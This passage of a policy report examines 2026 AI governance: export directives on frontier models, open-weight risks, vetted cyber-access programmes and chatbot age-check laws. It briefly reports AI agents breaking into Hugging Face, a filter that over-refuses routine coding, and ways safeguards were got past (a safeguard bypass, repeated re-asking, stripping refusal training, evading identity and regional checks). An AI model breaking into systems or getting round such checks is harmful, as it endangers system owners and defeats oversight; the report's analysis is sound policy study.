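The accord covers training, which the June order did not address except for early access to finished or nearly finished models. It was partly a response to the summer's accidents, and it calls on companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But it gives the government no power to stop a model, and companies do not need an auditor's approval before a release. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei,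 Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date.

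The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary. A company could meet every deadline on the list and still release a dangerous model in February.

### Licensing in all but name

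Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, although no single one created a licensing regime. In Conner's view, they together gave the president control over the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it is released to the public. In remarks quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, Ball describes an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". The White House responds that participation is voluntary and that the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

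If OpenAI had refused, no AI law would have prevented it from launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But two weeks earlier, a government directive had forced its main rival, Anthropic, to take its best models off the market. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, OpenAI had just seen a company turn down the government and then receive an order. Conner treats the directive as an implicit threat to every later release.

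Some of the evidence supports the White House. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so its cooperation began before the directive. Axios reports that the company had expected it might need to stagger the release. OpenAI may have thought a short delay was prudent, or good politics. But it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", and Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news".

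Conner's description fits what happened in June. The word "voluntary" accurately describes OpenAI's legal position but captures little of the choice the company faced. The evidence that a standing system exists is weaker, consisting mainly of two cases from the same month and a framework that outsiders have not seen. The White House will have the stronger argument if the framework contains no penalty for staying out and a company later launches a covered model without joining and faces no consequences. Publishing the framework would show whether it contains such a penalty.

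An applicant for a formal licence normally knows what to submit and can expect written reasons for a refusal. Under informal licensing, OpenAI had neither protection, though it had to do much of what an applicant does. The administration avoided the political difficulty of asking Congress for a licensing law.

### How the controls performed

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Binding export directive | Request |
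| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated concern | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Security, especially hacking |
| Customers with access meanwhile | None for two weeks, then over 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies at first |
| Delay for the public | 19 days | 13 days |

The system's main strength was speed. One letter stopped a model in use around the world within hours, which was possible only because Anthropic hosted the models. The government then took 18 days to lift the controls, although testers could probably answer the most important question, whether weaker models could do the same thing, in a few days. The delay to GPT-5.6 was short compared with the several months that companies in China now plan for, but it came on top of a month of private meetings.

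There were almost no clear standards. The June directive set no threshold for how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act, and the industry had no agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The measure would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored near zero on the first criterion. But like a moving compute threshold, this criterion loosens as other models improve, so a bypass could score low even if it exposed abilities that everyone would have found alarming a year earlier.

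Timing partly explains the unequal treatment of the two companies, since Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But GPT-5.5 was also public and faced no restriction, although according to Anthropic's tests it could do what Amazon had made Fable do. Many observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Ball could not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. The later restriction of OpenAI's models supports the explanation of caution but does not rule out that Anthropic was targeted. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who has publicly attacked Anthropic, is a vice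 chair of the task force that now meets the companies.

Conner also worries that a secret framework could allow favouritism. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both examples as hypothetical. Smaller developers are at a disadvantage even without favouritism, because few could station experts in Washington for weeks or offer the government computing power.

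Neither company had a practical way to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. That leaves mainly constitutional claims, which could take far longer than 18 days. In OpenAI's case, if the White House neither granted nor withheld permission, there was no decision for a judge to review. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a written order and allow courts to review final orders.

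Lawful users lost access to the best models for several weeks, though they could still use older ones. The loss was probably greatest for the defenders who had Mythos 5. The June order had directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools of this kind, including covered models where appropriate. Ten days later, the directive cut off Mythos 5 for organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own software. No public evidence shows that either delay prevented an attack, although a prevented attack would leave little trace. Anthropic's new filter also flags more harmless requests than the old one, particularly in routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

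## Choosing who may receive a model

How a developer distributes a model determines how much control the developer keeps, and a government can usually act only through that control. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, for example, the June directive could not have taken the model away from anyone who had already downloaded it. A developer can publish open weights, sell general hosted access to nearly anyone who pays, or offer vetted access to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

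| | Open weights | General hosted access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider can monitor | Only use on its own servers | Most requests and answers | Requests and answers, matched to a known user and purpose |
| Provider can correct | Later versions only | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | The same, and the filters for a single customer |
| Provider can withdraw | Nothing that people have downloaded | An account or the whole model | One customer's extra abilities, an account or the whole model |

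Even providers that host their own models cannot always see how they are used. Some business customers have contracts that prevent the provider from keeping records of their requests. Others reach the model through another company, as many of Claude's users do. OpenAI mentioned both situations in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) when it warned that its more permissive hacking models might come with limits. Anthropic keeps data on all use of Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

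### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The filters that screen requests to a hosted model stay on the provider's servers when someone downloads the weights. Refusal training comes with the download because it teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. But people who have the weights can often remove it easily, as AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without removing the training, by asking again until the model complied. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

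If a publisher discovers a dangerous ability in a model after release, it can publish a safer version, but the people who most want that ability will keep the old one.

Governments can still regulate some of the parties involved, starting with the company that first publishes the weights. They can require approval before the upload or fine the company afterwards, which may discourage the next release. They can also require a delay. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of a newer model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and meanwhile let selected security partners use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over the model once the weights were out. Two weeks gives the partners little time to fix software. A law could instead require developers to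 offer every strong model as a hosted service for several months before releasing its weights, so that users would discover its unexpected abilities while the developer could still withdraw it.

A government can also order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove a model. That would stop many casual users but do little against a criminal gang, because anyone who kept the files can post them on a foreign site or pass them on directly, as users did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

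Businesses that use the model are easier to find, because the largest models need a lot of hardware. The Beijing company Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 19 of them just to hold the weights, and few people own that many. A government could forbid cloud companies from hosting the model, or banks and software firms from building products on it.

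But a criminal could rent 19 chips for $38 an hour, or $2 each, without telling the cloud company which model they were for. The hardware needed to match a given level of performance also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

### The rise and repeal of export rules on weights

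The United States briefly had a general export rule for model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which mainly concerned chips but also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. There were exceptions for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries.

The rule exempted published weights, since American export law generally does not cover information that anyone can already obtain. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the largest open model, because controlling them would have achieved little.

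In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security recounts. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came thirteen months later, probably from the same department. It went further than the repealed rule in one respect, because it controlled who could use models whose weights stayed with Anthropic and its cloud partners, whereas the rule controlled the movement of weights.

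China may now do more than the United States to restrict open weights. In October 2026 it proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). If officials applied these rules to general-purpose models, Moonshot and Z.ai might need permission before publishing weights that foreigners can download. But the proposal seems aimed at specialised tools, so it might not cover a model that is good at hacking because it is good at programming.

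### The case for openness and the case against

Researchers need to examine and change a model's weights to trace how it reaches an answer or to test how easily someone could retrain it to be dangerous. AISI, which warns about the risks of open models, uses them in some of its safety research. Open models also let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own computers, and the developer cannot alter or retire a version that the hospital has tested.

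Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) emphasises independence from the large AI companies. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla calculated in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much.

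Independence matters to large companies as well. Fable 5's customers lost access to the model for 19 days in June, while anyone running an open model could keep working. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Vetted access might have solved that problem, but only if Hugging Face had applied before the attack.

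The case against openness is that these same freedoms help attackers. An attacker can keep an open model on a private computer, remove its safeguards and try the same attack a thousand times without anyone noticing. A provider that hosts its model will miss some attacks, but it may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Attackers also benefit from the low price of open models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

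Most of the benefits come from models that pose little danger. A cassava model needs no restriction, and a rule limited to the strongest systems would leave nearly everything on Hugging Face unrestricted. The dispute is about the few most capable models, whose abilities are useful both to a company investigating a break-in and to the people who broke in. For those models, delaying publication may be better than forbidding it. A researcher who receives the weights a year late still gets much of their value, and defenders have had a year to repair their software. A business that wants to be independent of the large AI companies benefits less from a delayed release, because it would always be working with last year's model.

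An American ban would also have limited reach. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Forbidding Amazon to publish Ergo would leave the stronger Chinese model available and encourage American businesses to depend on it. According to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it" over the summer.

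### How long a restriction helps

Keeping a model's abilities away from the public works only until someone publishes an open model with similar abilities. Several groups have measured how long that takes by looking at what the best open model can do and finding when a closed model could first do the same.

| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
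| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks that each require one hacking skill, but nearly seven months on a simulated attack that required many steps in a row. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on the public questions, deliberately or not. Companies' own comparisons need even more caution. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, but Epoch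 AI placed it six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking overall.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in early April 2026. If open models lag by six to seven months, one would match it between early October and early November. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

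This comparison used Mythos 5, released in June, rather than the Preview from April. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than the Preview at cybersecurity, so an open model had very probably matched the Preview by November, about seven months after Anthropic restricted it. The gap was only five months when measured from the release of Mythos 5.

There were good reasons to expect a longer delay. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models had stayed six to seven months behind the trend, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview around May or June 2027. In July 2026, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. The model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s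 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot produced a model on the level of Mythos 5 only three months later.

Moonshot had also tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It removed hacking-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, but kept the model's general programming skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The release did not do so, because Anthropic already had stronger models by then. The precautions may have made the model less dangerous, but they did not keep it below the level that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with code, because a model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also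 find the flaws in it. A developer may therefore be unable to remove one skill without damaging the other.

In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had already made restricting Mythos pointless. That was premature, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for hacking at its release, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By November Uren's argument was much stronger, at least for the version of Mythos that Anthropic had restricted in April. The restriction gave defenders several months, and its value depends on what they did with that time.

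### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use Mythos before attackers had anything comparable. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. The model's weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, so the company could end anyone's access.

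In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers to the power, water and healthcare industries. It chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

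This is a reasonable way to allocate a scarce and dangerous tool, but it leaves out nearly everyone who may need it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were one in a thousand of them. A local water utility might benefit when its supplier repaired a flaw, but it could not use the model to examine software its own staff wrote.

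The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, about two months after the programme began. This is the best evidence that vetted access helps, though it comes from Anthropic, which runs the programme, and the figure includes flaws that have not been fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws was now the slow part of the work.

A security fix can put users at risk until they install it. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click by the victim. A few months' head start therefore helps a company that can update its users' software overnight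 much more than it helps a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

Anthropic's June report on Glasswing gives no figures for leaks or attempted misuse. An approved employee could copy a list of unrepaired flaws or lend an account to a friend, and each new partner adds people who could do so. Such a leak is less serious than a leak of weights because Anthropic can close the account, although it cannot take back a copied list.

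### Programmes that security workers can apply to

OpenAI began with a broader approach. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refused fewer hacking requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group of users. OpenAI argued that no company should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective identity checks that it could increasingly automate.

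Since then, the two companies' policies have become more alike. OpenAI now has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. An individual adult can apply for Blue, which reduces refusals on some models. Only approved organisations can apply for Red, which is required for reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even Red customers need separate approval for another model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic has opened its programme to many more people, and since October it has offered the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

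Defense Access, the lowest tier, is for work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Anthropic's Red Team Access is for people who attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also attest that it has run background checks on its staff. Up to 75 people at each organisation can have access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks but currently takes longer because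 of high demand.

Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows at most 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government review each application together. This tier of a private company's access programme already resembles a government licence.

These rules exclude some legitimate users. A freelance tester without a company cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record, nor can a new firm with no accreditation and less than a year of trading. A security company needs separate approval before using the models on behalf of its clients. Another weakness is that much of the security evidence comes from applicants themselves. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they use secure logins and company-controlled devices, which takes much less work than inspecting them but relies on their honesty.

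Anthropic normally keeps data on what approved members do, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. At every tier, it forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days or keep using the ordinary models. A regulator could require similar tiers by law, adding written reasons for refusals and a way to appeal them.

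### One model with two levels of access

People who don't apply can still use Fable, the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards. Its filters screen for risky requests in biology and hacking. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Fable 5.1 either refuses these requests or passes them to a weaker Opus model.

Handing over a request makes a false positive less harmful, because a programmer whose harmless question looks suspicious still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. On one set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The loss may therefore be very small for most scientific work. Security professionals lose much more, because most of their work could serve either attack or defence, and Anthropic built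 Fable 5 to block such work.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to use Mythos without sending it instructions, which Anthropic added in August. A business customer selects some of its own code, Mythos scans it, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Because customers cannot instruct Mythos, they cannot ask it to write an attack. This lets far more defenders benefit from the model at much lower risk. The lower risk still depends on customers scanning only their own code. Anyone can download the source code of a popular open-source program, and a list of its flaws would be useful to an attacker too.

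### Identity checks, regional bans and resellers

Vetting works only if the person using the account is the person the provider approved. Resellers get around it by opening accounts in their own names or in false names, then forwarding requests from customers the provider would have turned away. The provider sees only the reseller's account and computers. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or pass it on to outsiders, and Anthropic removes members who serve customers without approval, but both companies must detect a violation before they can act on it.

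Technical rules can make access harder to pass on. Many customers connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it, so a customer could sell the key or a thief could steal it. Anthropic therefore makes Defense Access members replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting keys from them. OpenAI checks that requests to GPT-6 Cyber come from an approved network address. Both measures are effective against a stolen key, but a dishonest customer can still log in properly and type in someone else's requests.

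Regional bans are weaker, because they usually rely on a network address, a phone number and a payment card to tell where a user is. A user in a banned country can disguise the address with a virtual private network and borrow or buy the phone number and card. A company there can also set up a subsidiary in a permitted country. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, responded to this in September 2025 by refusing customers that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. Enforcing such a rule requires ownership records, which are easy to get for listed companies but hard to get for shell companies.

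In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, no more than a busy ordinary user might have, so a provider looking at one account at a time could easily miss the scheme. The provider would have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or identical questions.

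If the accusation is right, weak identity checks on hosted models can also help open models catch up with closed ones sooner, because a company can copy a closed model's abilities into weights that it then publishes. Outsiders cannot tell how much such copying contributed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, if it did at all.

Stricter checks would hinder large-scale copying more than individual misuse. If people would rent out their identities, including the live selfie, for $50 each, a hacker who needs one account would pay $50, while a company that needs 24,000 would have to pay $1.2 million and find 24,000 willing people, some of whom would reveal the scheme. Red Team Access is harder to obtain with a false identity because the applicant would also need a credible company, certified testers and evidence of past work. That would stop most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could set up such a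 company if it was willing to wait a year.

Requiring everyone to show a passport would also burden hundreds of millions of people who only want help with a letter or a spreadsheet, create large stores of identity documents that could be stolen, and exclude people who have no documents. Checking only those who want the dangerous abilities avoids most of these problems. This method fails when the law restricts the whole service for a particular group, as age limits on chatbots do, because the provider then has to find out whether each user belongs to that group.

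## Setting an age limit: legal duties and ways to check age

From 1 January 2027, New York and California will require chatbot companies either to establish which users are under 18 or to treat all users as if they were. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, lists three more California laws on social media and age checks due to start the same day. People call all of these laws age limits, but their effects are very different.

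### Excluding minors, removing features and changing the default

The strictest age limits ban minors from a service altogether. A 2025 Minnesota bill would have barred them from companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News. How much access minors lose under such a ban depends on how the law defines a companion chatbot, because many teenagers use the same chatbot for company and for homework.

A narrower rule lets minors keep their accounts but removes certain features. In November 2025 the companion service Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, but still let them use the characters to make videos and stories. New York's social media law, the SAFE for Kids Act, takes the same approach. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), if a parent does not consent to a personalised feed, the platform must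 still let the child see the available content without one.

Under a safer default, an account starts with protective settings that can later be changed by a parent or by a user who proves to be an adult. A company can apply these settings to everyone without knowing anyone's age.

An adult mistaken for a minor loses the whole service under an exclusion rule, but under a safer default may lose only the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations until the provider corrects the error.

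### The New York and California laws

New York's law removes features. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, covers any generative AI system that users can address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT, Claude and apps sold as virtual friends. The law exempts systems that businesses use internally, and customer-service, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State had objected to almost the same definition in an earlier version, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that it would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

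The law lists 12 unsafe features. Among other things, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, promote self-harm or produce sexually explicit material. It also may not use personal or health information that the user gave it in a previous session or more than 12 hours earlier.

Some of these bans could affect ordinary teaching. A maths tutor that remembered a pupil's worry about last week's exam would probably break the rule on personal information, and "I think your second draft is better" might count as an opinion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

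California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September, combines feature limits with safer defaults. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots, because a product can be capable of companionship without being designed for it.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists 14 behaviours, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A child's account must also start with lasting memory and push notifications switched off, and with limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

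| | New York, S9051B | California, Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Nearly all general-purpose chatbots | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Barred for minors | 12 features, outright | 14 behaviours, which the company must take reasonable measures to prevent |
| Parents' role | Cannot permit a barred feature | Can change the default settings |
| Proof of age | An approved check before the company offers an unsafe feature | A device signal or another reasonable check, unless everyone gets the protections |
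| Age data | Delete immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it | No specific duty to delete |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | Age duty on 1 January 2027, most others on 1 July |

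The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as set to become the first state to prohibit certain companion features for minors outright. An outright ban is harder to comply with than California's law, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a 15-year-old. A company whose chatbot does so can defend itself in California by showing that it took reasonable measures, but in New York it would depend more on the attorney general's restraint in enforcing the law.

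New York's law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be a minor. A company still can't avoid the law by never asking users' ages, because it may not offer an unsafe feature to anyone until it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. A company that doesn't want to check ages has to remove the unsafe features for adults too.

The permitted methods will change during the first month. Until 25 January, the chatbot law's temporary rule requires a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must use several methods, including one that does not rely on government identification. This requirement is part of the temporary rule, which accepts a method that keeps the user anonymous as an alternative. From 25 January, companies must follow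 the rules that New York's attorney general wrote for the SAFE for Kids Act.

The deletion duty is also stronger in New York. Adam's Law restricts how companies use and sell children's personal information, but those limits do not cover an adult's passport scan, which only California's general privacy law would protect.

If a negligent fault affected 10,000 children, California could collect at most $50 million for one violation. New York could collect $250 million if a court counted one violation per child, and more if it counted one per message.

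### Bills in Congress and the Australian code

The federal bills also differ in how they would treat minors. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for under-18s and require all chatbot users to prove their age with more than a typed birth date. The CHAT Act would also require age checks but let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, except for sexually explicit conversations. The House's SAFE BOTS Act, the least strict of the three as introduced, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are talking to AI and to suggest breaks. It would apply only where the company knew or deliberately ignored the user's age, and it would override state laws on the same matters. Like the release bills, all three lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

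In Australia, an industry code in force since 9 March 2026 requires companies offering AI companion chatbots to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material from children, and to check users' ages if the chatbot can produce such material. The online safety regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A company can largely avoid the checks by preventing its chatbot from producing this material for anyone. New York's law gives companies a similar choice, but it covers so many ordinary features of conversation that few companies would want to remove them for everyone.

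### How companies can check age

Self-declaration asks the user to type a birth date or tick a box. It costs almost nothing, but a child can get past it by lying. New York's stopgap therefore accepts it only from people who say they are minors, since an adult gains little by pretending to be one.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of tampering and usually compares the photograph with a live selfie. This is the most direct evidence of age, but some adults have no document and others do not want to send one to a chatbot company. In a newer, cryptographic version, an issuer such as a state licensing office puts a signed credential on the user's phone, which then proves that its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed rules would permit this.

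Facial age estimation can work without identifying anyone. Developers train a model on many faces of known age, and the model then estimates the age of a new face, for example as 19.4 years. The provider compares this estimate with a cut-off, often after checking that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph.

Age inference uses other facts about the user. Verifymy, an age-checking company, can infer age from an email address alone. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026), its chief operating officer says the company looks at where people have used the address before, such as with a mortgage lender, credit card company or utility. A link to a mortgage is good evidence that someone is an adult, but the lack of one is little evidence that someone is a minor, so the result will be inconclusive for many young adults.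 Other systems infer age from how a person uses the service.

Parental consent lets an adult lift a restriction but does not establish the child's age. The company therefore has to confirm that the adult is the child's parent, which is harder than confirming adulthood. ZwillGen notes that under New York's social media rules, the platform must also get the child's agreement before contacting the parent. This protects a teenager who would rather accept the restricted version than have a parent learn about the account.

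The last method collects the user's age on the phone or computer. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), the account holder enters the user's age or birth date when setting up a device. The operating system converts it into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. An app must request the bracket when the user downloads and launches it, and its developer is then legally presumed to know the user's age range. A family enters the information once per device, and the app does not need the birth date.

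But the signal is only as accurate as the age entered when the device was set up. Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* contrasts this self-reporting with laws in Texas and Utah, which require commercially reasonable verification. California is inconsistent because its proposed social media rules, which also set the standard for chatbots when there is no signal, reject self-declaration, yet the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* accepts an adult signal from a device as actual knowledge unless the company has clear and convincing information to the contrary. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 30 when setting up a phone could therefore pass as an adult in every app on it.

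Many devices will send no signal at first. Under the 2025 text, operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to ask for users' ages on devices set up before January 2027, though GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) shows that the state amended the act again in September. People who use a chatbot through a web browser may not send a signal either. In both cases the company needs another way to check age. California's standard for those checks was still a proposal when the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) reported that officials were reviewing public comments.

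### Errors near the age of 18

Facial estimation has had the most independent testing. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs from government collections. On visa photographs, the best algorithm was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best in a 2014 test.

An average error of three years matters little for a child of nine, but it makes the method unreliable for a 17-year-old. If estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years, about 45 per cent of people aged 17 and a half would get an estimate of 18 or more. EFF (2025), which opposes mandatory age checks, used NIST's results to make the same point in comments to California, citing rates above 40 per cent for 17-year-olds.

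New York's rules are stricter than that. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the largest share of minors that a method may wrongly pass as adults:

| Age | Maximum share passed as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

Under the rules, a minor wrongly classified as an adult is a false positive, because the tests are meant to identify adults. The same error is a false negative in a system meant to identify minors and restrict them.

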